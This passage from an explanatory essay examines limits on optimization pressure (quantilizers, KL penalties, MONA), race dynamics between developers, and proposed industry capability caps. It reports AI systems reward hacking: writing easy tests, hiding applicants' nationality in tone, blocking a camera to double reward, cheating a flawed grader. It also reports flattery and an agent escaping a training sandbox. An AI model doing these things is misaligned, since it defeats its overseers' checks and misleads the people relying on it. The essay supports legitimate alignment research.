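In the last row, the base distribution produces a thousand catastrophes for every success. If the proxy gives those catastrophes the highest scores, the quantilizer will choose one every time. Raising q to 0.001 would bring the risk back down to one in a thousand, but the quantilizer would then succeed at most once in a million attempts.

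Trying again after each failure doesn't improve the ratio. With s at one in 1,000, a 0.1-quantilizer succeeds at most 1% of the time, so it needs about 100 attempts. Each attempt has up to a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe, so the total risk is up to about one in 1,000. Copying the base distribution until it succeeds takes about 1,000 attempts and carries the same total risk. In the worst case, quantilizing reduces the number of attempts but doesn't make each success safer. It does better if the proxy scores catastrophes below successes, but designers can't usually count on that.

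A KL limit does much worse on the same task. Raising the probability of success from one in 1,000 to near certainty takes a KL divergence of about 6.9 nats. A policy with that budget could instead raise the probability of the catastrophe from one in a million to 55%.

Quantilization suits tasks where the base distribution succeeds far more often than it causes disaster. Some researchers hope to use mildly optimizing systems to assist with alignment research, for example by running experiments. People already do that kind of work fairly well, so it is a reasonable target. A conceptual breakthrough that no one has yet made is much harder to reach this way.

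### Is mild effort better than chance?

In one forum dispute, a sceptic doubted that a system could do better than random choice without a lot of optimization. Another participant replied that people can easily imagine mild effort. For example, someone who helps a friend write a post without trying their hardest still doesn't type random letters.

The two sides had different starting points in mind. Mild optimization is useful when the base distribution already contains most of the skill that the task needs. Keeping the top 1% applies 6.6 bits of optimization, which yields a good post from drafts by competent writers but gibberish from random strings of letters. A similar objection from another discussion correctly notes that even the best 1% of all possible arrangements of Earth's atoms would be mostly worthless, but nobody proposes to quantilize over those arrangements.

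The sceptic also argued that mild optimization only weakens the selection for errors, and wouldn't help unless it kept the error finite no matter how powerful the system became. A quantilizer with a fixed q does this, because its bound on the proxy's expected overestimate holds however well it ranks the actions. But the same q also caps its chance of success at s/q, even if the system becomes more powerful.

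### Starting from a better base distribution

Designers could raise s by replacing ordinary human behaviour with that of experts, or with a more capable model. This improves the guarantee only if s rises by a larger factor than c. Serious harm takes competence, as Marklund and colleagues pointed out, so both may rise together. These invented figures show how the guarantee could first improve and then get worse:

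| Base distribution | Success rate | Catastrophe rate | Highest chance of catastrophe at reliable success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| Experts | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| A very capable model | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 2% |

The capable model looks like the best choice in ordinary testing. In a few dozen trials, testers would see it succeed half the time but could easily miss its higher catastrophe rate.

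A base distribution that already succeeds half the time needs little further optimization. In that case, most of the optimization happened in whatever process produced the capable model, and the limit doesn't restrict that process.

### Splitting the task

People may rarely complete a long task even if they often get each step right. In the earlier ten-step example, people complete the task once in 1,024 attempts, but an agent that keeps the better half of the options at each step could succeed every time.

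Suppose people also cause a catastrophe once in a million attempts. If every catastrophe comes from a single bad step, the agent's total risk is at most two in a million. If catastrophes come from combinations of steps that each look harmless, the limit rises to about one in 1,000, which is also the limit for a quantilizer that ranks whole plans and is strict enough to succeed reliably.

Splitting a task into steps is therefore attractive, but it requires a proxy that can judge each step, and it helps least when one step contains most of the difficulty. A proof may consist of many routine steps and one idea that a mathematician would have once in a billion attempts. The system needs a q of about one in a billion at that step, however the designers divide the work.

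Designers could also limit only some kinds of behaviour. Taylor suggested what MIRI calls "targeted-impact" quantilization, which keeps the agent's impact low in a restricted domain without requiring a low impact overall. An agent designing an aircraft wing might search freely among wing shapes but handle money and computers much as people do. Designers would need to know where the danger lies, though, and for a system that designs new molecules, it may be in the design itself.

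### Limiting the planning horizon

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting how far ahead training optimizes, instead of how far the agent moves from a base distribution. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so an agent can learn to corrupt its own evaluation in early steps to get more reward later.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training makes the agent maximize, at each step,

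immediate reward + approval.

The approval comes from an overseer, who predicts how useful the action will be without seeing what it leads to. Later rewards do not affect the training of earlier actions. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why each step is a good idea.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards:

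- **Programming.** A language model wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first reward covered whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests and poor code. With MONA it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- **Loan decisions.** A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model hid nationality in its tone, for instance by describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. With MONA, it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.
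- **A grid world.** An agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw a box go in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box.

Shortening the agent's horizon, like the other limits, trades performance for safety. In the grid world, a longer horizon made camera-blocking more likely, but it also helped the agent complete the task when the overseer's approval was noisy.

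An agent trained with MONA can do better than its overseer. If approval equals the future reward that an expert would expect after each action, the agent earns at least as much as the expert, because the expert's choice is always available and the agent departs from it only when another action has a higher expected total. This applies to measured reward, so it doesn't guarantee higher true value if the reward is wrong.

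MONA can be used for tasks that people can't do themselves, as long as they can judge the steps, and judging a plan is often easier than inventing it. But it still excludes some of the best strategies. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because the overseer wouldn't approve of it.

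Judging steps by their results would allow such moves, but it also brings back the original problem. When the researchers in the loan task based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from the rewritten text, the model again learned to hide nationality. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a reproduction of the grid-world test, describes the choice of approval signal as an open problem. If approval depends entirely on outcomes, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

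MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step, such as code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers. Designers have to make each step small enough to judge, which could be very restrictive for a system that can do serious harm in one step. The experiments with language models had only two steps per task, so they provide little evidence of how much MONA would reduce performance on long, difficult tasks.

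### Tasks with an exact proxy

AlphaGo could safely learn a move that nobody understood because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When a high score always means a good result, the score has no errors that optimization could exploit, so limiting optimization only makes the result worse.

Mathematical proof comes close to this. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof shows that a smooth outside force can make the equations "blow up", meaning that they predict infinite speeds. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for about 88 hours, and OpenAI estimated that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. An OpenAI statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison said it took another 17 hours to convert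 the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and verify it.

According to Scientific American, Lean's approval "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct. A sound checker rejects a wrong proof even if 10,000 agents have searched for it. People mainly still need to check whether the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask. Keeping the agents close to ordinary human attempts would have made the proof harder to find without making it more reliable.

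But the checker is an exact test only of whether the theorem is true. Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (posted by Terence Tao, 2026), calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, and that other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching the ideas. AI companies, they say, often announce solutions too quickly to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or credit earlier work.

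This is a Goodhart argument. For generations, people trusted solutions as a proxy for understanding because human mathematicians needed to understand a problem to solve it, but AI systems may not. The declaration warns that mass-producing true or false verdicts could harm the field, though it offers no measurements of lost understanding.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding changes over time. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs and arguments too long for any one person to absorb. A proof found by AI may take many people to interpret, but so do some human proofs.

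Even if the medallists are right, a weaker search might not help, because it would produce fewer proofs without making them clearer. Companies could put more effort into explaining each proof and give mathematicians time to study it. They could also train models to write good explanations, but no checker can score an explanation exactly. A reward model for clarity would be a flawed proxy, and strong optimization against it could teach a model to write explanations that only seem clear.

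## Will developers keep limits when stronger optimization pays?

If a limit on optimization makes a system less useful, a developer who drops it gains an advantage over those who keep it. The others then have a reason to loosen their own limits. By this argument, limits last only if they barely reduce usefulness, if developers agree to keep them, or if a government requires them.

### A race to the bottom

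Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this pressure as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
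- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

A limit on optimization is one kind of precaution, so a tighter limit corresponds to a higher s.

Suppose two teams compete, with µ = 1 and e = 1. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and there is never a disaster. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time, and its chance of winning without a disaster rises from 50% to about 54%. The other team's chance of winning falls to 40.5%, so it has a reason to cut its safety too.

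The cuts end at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own safety. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut δ raises a team's chance of winning by δ/µ. Winning is worth se more to the team than letting a rival win. But the cut also adds δ to the risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, which gives

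s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if that number is above 1. In the example, s is 0.5. The winner causes a disaster half the time, and each team succeeds only 25% of the time, compared with 50% if both had stayed completely safe.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

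| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always increases the risk. More teams usually do too, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

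The model also shows why developers can keep limits that put them at little competitive disadvantage. When µ is large, skill matters much more than skimping on safety, so a team gains little by taking risks. Five teams with full enmity and no information all choose complete safety once µ reaches 5.

In the race model, there is one winner, a disaster is equally bad for everyone, and precautions always slow a team down. The last assumption often fails for limits on optimization. In several experiments described earlier, models trained with a KL penalty ended up better than models trained without one. A developer would keep such a penalty even in a fierce race, so the race argument applies only to limits that reduce performance.

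### Dropping the KL penalty

Some developers have recently dropped the KL penalty for tasks where fixed rules check the answers. Ackermann and colleagues cite two families of open models, GLM-4.5 and Olmo, as examples, and report that the penalty slows training and may not improve performance. DeepSeek kept the penalty for R1-Zero but loosened it by regularly updating the reference model.

Competition could explain this, since slower training takes more time and money. But a developer with no rivals might have made the same choice, because with an exact checker the penalty has little to protect against and can lower accuracy, as it did in one of the maths experiments described earlier.

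If competition alone led developers to drop the penalty, they would also be expected to drop it when a reward model or an AI judge scores the answers. Ackermann and colleagues warn that doing so risks reward hacking, and all their examples of dropped penalties involve rule-based rewards. This pattern seems better explained by technical judgement than by competition, but the evidence is limited because it comes from a few developers who publish their methods.

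The judgement is sound only if the checks are exact. With the flawed grader in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, the model trained without a KL penalty was more accurate than the one trained with it, but it also learned to cheat. A developer who compared the two models only on accuracy would drop the penalty and end up with a model that cheats.

Large training runs provide many chances for such flaws. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence suggests that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If 1% of 3,000 environments had an exploitable flaw, a model would train on 30 flawed ones. A developer could keep the penalty except in environments with well-tested checkers, but testing the checkers also takes time that a rival might not spend.

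### When overoptimization hurts the developer

Developers have their own reasons to stop before overoptimization spoils a product. Users could see GPT-4o's flattery in ordinary conversations, and within days OpenAI began withdrawing the update that caused it. A company that kept optimizing for users' approval this way would risk losing them.

This incentive to keep limits is weaker when the damage is hidden, delayed or borne by other people. Suppose that dropping a limit earns a developer $5 million and causes $20 million in damage. The developer loses money if more than a quarter of the damage comes back to the company, for example through lost customers. If almost all of the damage falls on outsiders, or appears only after the company has beaten its rivals, dropping the limit pays. Customers are also unlikely to notice misbehavior that only rare prompts trigger, so the market gives little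 protection against it.

Even so, companies have accepted some competitive disadvantage without an agreement. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training sandbox. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no specific incident prompted the delay. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to Gangwar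 (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

These decisions are evidence against the idea that competition makes all restraint impossible. They don't contradict the race model, in which teams usually keep some precautions at equilibrium, but fewer than they would all prefer. A six-week delay also gives up much less than a permanent limit, and Anthropic wants other companies to do the same.

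### Proposals for a shared limit

In the race model, teams do better if they can agree to take more precautions than they would in equilibrium. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such an agreement in November 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Companies would set common limits using perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor AI.

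Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next token as if ten tokens were equally likely. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so either can be calculated from the other.

A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for agreed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, which is the race argument. But Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that broke the rules. Without checks and penalties,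 each company would still gain by cheating, like the team that cuts its safety to 0.9.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams as another way to reduce risk. But merging teams would reduce competition, which OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits with giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

### Limiting capability is not limiting pressure on a proxy

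A perplexity cap limits how capable a model can be when pretraining ends, but not how hard later training pushes it towards a high proxy score. A company could stay within the cap and then run reinforcement learning against a flawed reward model for as long as it liked. A model could also break the cap without any reinforcement learning.

The difference was central to Anthropic's reply on December 4. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed shared measurements and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that loss misses progress from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index of general capability:

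| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A cap at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan's second drawback is that companies could easily game the measure by changing training in ways that make the loss look worse without weakening the model. This is Goodhart's law again, with perplexity as the proxy for capability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick but might struggle to tell whether a new training objective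 was an attempt to cheat or a real improvement.

The third drawback matters most for mild optimization. If companies can't improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. A cap on capability could therefore lead developers to optimize flawed proxies harder.

Reinforcement learning and other later improvements could also make up for much of the lost progress. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open models with a given perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best open models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the same holds, especially if a cap leaves companies no other way to improve.

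A cap can also become more tempting to break the longer it lasts. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies would keep discovering better training methods they weren't allowed to use. If a cap halved progress for a year, a company that broke it might quickly gain up to six months' worth. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because it would buy time and create a standard that companies could improve, but they would prefer that it also restrict research into new training methods.

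Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the results. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes audited reports of how companies use their computing power, with a cap on the share that goes to making models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to establish a more lasting policy.

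Such agreements depend on companies sharing information, but in the race model, sharing increases the risk if no agreement follows. Pachocki acknowledged part of this problem when he said that publishing OpenAI's figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). However, Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

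An agreement on proxy pressure itself would require more detailed information than any of these proposals. Companies would have to report how far each model had moved from its original base distribution, including any resets of the reference model and search at the time of use. Auditors would also have to examine the rewards, because a small move under a flawed judge may do more harm than a large one under an exact checker.

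## Does a safe limit stay safe as systems become more capable?

An unchanged limit can stop being safe as systems become more capable. A quantilizer's cap holds no matter how well the agent ranks its options, but only while the base distribution stays the same. Developers usually build each new system on a more capable model, which changes that distribution. A cap on training steps also allows more optimization if the new model learns more from each step. Marklund and colleagues offer a theory of why a proxy that is harmless for a weak agent could be disastrous for a strong one.

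### A definition of catastrophe

In the model, the designers first choose a proxy that scores outcomes, regardless of how the agent brings them about. The agent then learns how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score. True reward lies between −1 and 1.

The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines:

- The contemporary value is the best average true reward of any policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designers' wishes. An untrained neural network controlling a humanoid robot is such a policy. The robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
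- The primordial value is the best average true reward when a highly capable agent maximizes a reward function chosen with no such information. A superintelligent robot that maximized an untrained network's rating of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable.

Marklund and colleagues have in mind settings where the primordial value is far lower than the value of doing nothing. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two values. The definition is broad, because designers who set the threshold at the value of doing nothing would count anything worse as catastrophic.

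### How many bits a safe proxy needs

The main theorem concerns how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain. To keep a highly capable agent above the threshold, the proxy needs at least

D/p bits.

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could produce it on purpose, averaged over the environments the agent might face. D is a KL divergence, measured in bits, that grows as the threshold rises further above the primordial value.

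Suppose every outcome is either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0), one in 1,000 is safe, and the designers want a safe result at least half the time. D is then about 4 bits. If any given outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A simplified version of the proof explains why:

1. Divide the outcomes at random into a million groups. The agent will be able to reach only one group.
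2. The designers have to write the proxy before they know which group that is.
3. The agent will choose the highest-scoring outcome in the reachable group, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in about half of all the groups.
4. This takes about 4 bits per group. Rewards in different groups are unrelated, so the bits add up.

Four million bits is only half a megabyte, which designers could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. For a coding agent that runs an energy grid, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

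That estimate may be much too high. It counts the bits needed to write out an outcome in full, whereas D depends on the bits needed to identify a safe one. If one outcome in a million is safe, identifying one takes only about 20 bits.

### Independent rewards and a fixed objective

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no evidence about whether the next one is. But real reward models depend on generalizing from one case to another.

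A second theorem allows some generalization by grouping outcomes into clusters, with perfect generalization within each cluster and none between clusters. In this theorem, p becomes the chance of reaching the most attainable cluster. If p is one in 100, the minimum in the example falls from 4 million bits to 400 bits.

Marklund and colleagues doubt that generalization helps much, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. This argument is less convincing for broad clusters of outcomes. "The lights stay on all year" covers a vast number of logs, and a competent agent could probably produce one of them, even though it could almost never produce a particular one. If people's preferences mostly concern such broad categories, the bound becomes small. The theorem would then no longer prove that a safe proxy is hard to write, though it might still be.

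The other main assumption is that the designers never revise the proxy. In the example, designers who could wait until they knew which group was reachable would need about 4 bits instead of 4 million. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest updating the proxy continually. Designers would give feedback as they watch the agent, and the agent would ask when it is unsure. They do not settle when this would avert catastrophe. A capable agent might also learn to influence the feedback.

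They also don't show whether today's deployed models are safe. Developers often stop training early and then freeze the model's weights, so a deployed model may not be maximizing the proxy.

### Goldilocks' Law

If designers can't supply enough bits, they can restrain the agent instead. Marklund and colleagues have the restrained agent maximize

λ × average proxy score − KL,

where λ is the optimization pressure and KL is the divergence from an even mixture of the best uninformed policies. This is the ordinary KL penalty with λ = 1/β.

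The "Goldilocks' Law" states that for any budget of bits, however small, some proxy within that budget and some λ above zero together beat the contemporary value. This requires only that some of the starting policies might turn out better than others.

The proof uses the proxy

η × true reward + independent noise,

which contains as little information as one likes if η is small enough. As λ rises from zero, true value starts to increase at a rate of η times the average variance of true value among the starting policies. That rate is positive, so some small amount of pressure must help.

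The improvement can be tiny. If η and the variance are both 0.01, true value initially rises by only 0.0001 per unit of λ.

The theorem proves that a good level of pressure exists but gives no way to find it. The rate of change at λ = 0 shows only whether true value rises or falls at first, while the location of the peak depends on errors that matter under stronger pressure. The proof also assumes that the proxy's errors are unrelated to true value. For other proxies, the initial rate is the average covariance between proxy score and true value among the starting policies. If that covariance is negative, as it can be when a proxy overrates the most common behaviour, even slight pressure lowers true value.

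### Can designers locate the breaking point?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that designers can't know in advance where optimization will start to do harm. A trained model differs from what its designers want because its training objective is only a proxy, and because limited network capacity, finite data and imperfect training keep it from fully satisfying even that objective. Predicting when further optimization turns harmful would require knowing how common extreme errors are, and the paper concludes that nobody can know this because nobody can express the true objective mathematically.

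This conclusion is too strong for common errors. Experts can judge samples of a system's work without a formula for what makes it good, and Khalaf and colleagues used independent scores in this way to find the best number of draws. The argument is much stronger for rare errors, which a sample will probably miss, and for outcomes that experts can't judge. Designers may therefore find the point where average quality peaks but not know when a rare catastrophe becomes likely.

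*Take Goodhart Seriously* adds that designers also can't locate the capability level at which they would lose control of a system. Besides early stopping with a safety margin, it suggests limiting the model's size so that optimization can't go past a certain point. Both limits would have to stay safely below two unknown thresholds.

### Setting the limit from the proxy's reliability

In 2023 Jeremy Gillen proposed a way to choose a quantilizer's q without finding the breaking point. The agent would know how reliable its proxy is and optimize only as hard as that reliability justifies.

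Gillen replaces the single proxy score with a probability distribution over how valuable each policy might be. On average over the base distribution, the negative logarithm of the probability density that this model gives to the true value is at most B. If no policy becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, then the average under the new distribution satisfies

average loss + C ≤ (B + C)/q,

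where C is a constant that keeps every term from being negative. The agent considers every possible account of true value that meets this condition and chooses the distribution of policies with the best worst case. A smaller B allows it to optimize harder. The result is often a quantilizer, but it sometimes drops the highest-ranked policies too, if their estimates are very noisy.

Taylor had already derived a simpler version, in which designers know only that the proxy's average error is at most k. Gillen connected such limits to generalization bounds, which machine-learning researchers use to put an upper limit on a model's average error on new data. The simplest way to get such a bound is to test the proxy on examples it wasn't trained on, then add a margin for chance.

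Suppose errors lie between 0 and 1, and the average error on n test examples is 0.01. A standard inequality then gives, with 95% confidence,

k = 0.01 + √(ln 20/2n).

If proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the earlier example, the best q is √(2k) and the guaranteed true value is 1 − √(2k):

| Test examples | Bound on average error (k) | Fraction kept (q) | Guaranteed true value |
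|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.132 | 51% | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.049 | 31% | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 0.022 | 21% | 0.79 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.011 | 15% | 0.85 |

Bounds derived from theory alone need no separate test examples, but they can be very loose. Gillen cites a bound of about 16% on the error of an image classifier whose estimated true error was 1.8%. In the example above, a bound of 0.16 would mean keeping the top 57% instead of the top 19%.

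Catastrophes make the requirement much stricter. Suppose a catastrophe is worth 0 and ordinary results are worth between 0.999 and 1, again spread evenly. Selecting among ordinary results then gains very little, so k has to be below 0.0005 to justify any optimization. Establishing that would take at least 6,000 expert judgements without a single error.

The test examples also have to come from the base distribution in the situations where the agent will work, and someone has to know each example's true value. A more capable base model would need new tests, and there may be no reliable way to run them for work that experts can't judge. Gillen's toy examples used an invented bound.

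A commenter on the proposal pointed out that almost any limit, including a KL penalty, is the best answer to some worst-case problem, so a proof of optimality is useful only if the assumed errors resemble the real ones. Gillen agreed, but thought the proposal addressed the right problem and used a bound that designers could work out instead of guessing. Another commenter thought developers would always be tempted to allow slightly more optimization. Gillen hoped a q derived from evidence would be harder to tamper with than one set by hand.

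If designers can compute the bound, it is a better basis for a lasting limit than a fixed number of training steps. The limit loosens when designers learn more about what people want, but not merely because the system becomes more capable.

### A temporary measure or a lasting one?

Yudkowsky regards mild optimization as a way to reduce the strain on other safeguards. For example, designers might tell an agent to keep its side effects small, as judged by an imperfect measure. A strong optimizer would push that measure as low as possible and might exploit its flaws, while a mild one would stop once the measure was low enough. On this view, mildness could be useful for as long as other safeguards might have flaws, but Yudkowsky still wants designers to make every safeguard as sound as they can and not to rely on mildness to make up for a bad one.

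Gillen wants to combine limited optimization with value learning, in which an AI system learns what people want from evidence such as their choices. The system wouldn't need to learn all human values before doing useful work. It could learn to be less certain in situations unlike its training data, and avoid plans that lead to those situations. Gillen expects learning this uncertainty to be much easier than learning all human values.

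Gillen also sees limited systems as a temporary measure that would help alignment researchers develop a more permanent solution for stronger systems. The limit has to hold only until that work succeeds, but the systems have to be capable enough to help.

Roger Dearnaley argues in *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)* that capable value learners should need such limits less. Scientists have to notice when they are using a model outside the range where it works, and to allow for the likelihood that the most promising result in a large search is overestimated. An AI system that couldn't do this would be bad at science, and so less able to improve itself. A value learner with these skills would apply the same caution to its model of human preferences. It would avoid outcomes where that model might be wrong, and study people's preferences to extend the range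 where the model is reliable.

This would correct many honest mistakes, such as trusting the noisy estimates in the earlier ten-action example. But an agent can understand statistics perfectly and still pursue the wrong goal. If training teaches it to seek high ratings from people, deceiving them is an effective way to get those ratings, and better scientific reasoning won't correct this because the agent hasn't made a factual error.

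AI systems can already prove major theorems, yet recent models still exploit faulty tests. Dearnaley's argument covers only systems that try to learn and satisfy human preferences, so this doesn't refute it. Dearnaley also knew of no way to build all the necessary abilities with current deep-learning methods alone. Until someone finds a way, developers can't rely on greater capability to make limits unnecessary.

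### When safety depends on limited capability

Recent assessments suggest that today's safety margin depends heavily on what models can't yet do. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. The review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal report.

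The review matters for any limit whose safety depends on a system's weakness, though it didn't test mild optimization. Suppose a limit keeps a system from attempting something catastrophic more than once in 1,000 tasks, and the system succeeds in one attempt in 1,000. The risk is then at most one in a million per task. If the next model makes equally few attempts but succeeds half the time, the risk rises to one in 2,000. To return to the original risk, developers would have to make attempts 500 times rarer.

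Developers may get little warning before a safe limit stops being safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its misalignment assessment that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

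METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers the separate danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer who plans to tighten a limit when a model reaches such a threshold could therefore act too late.
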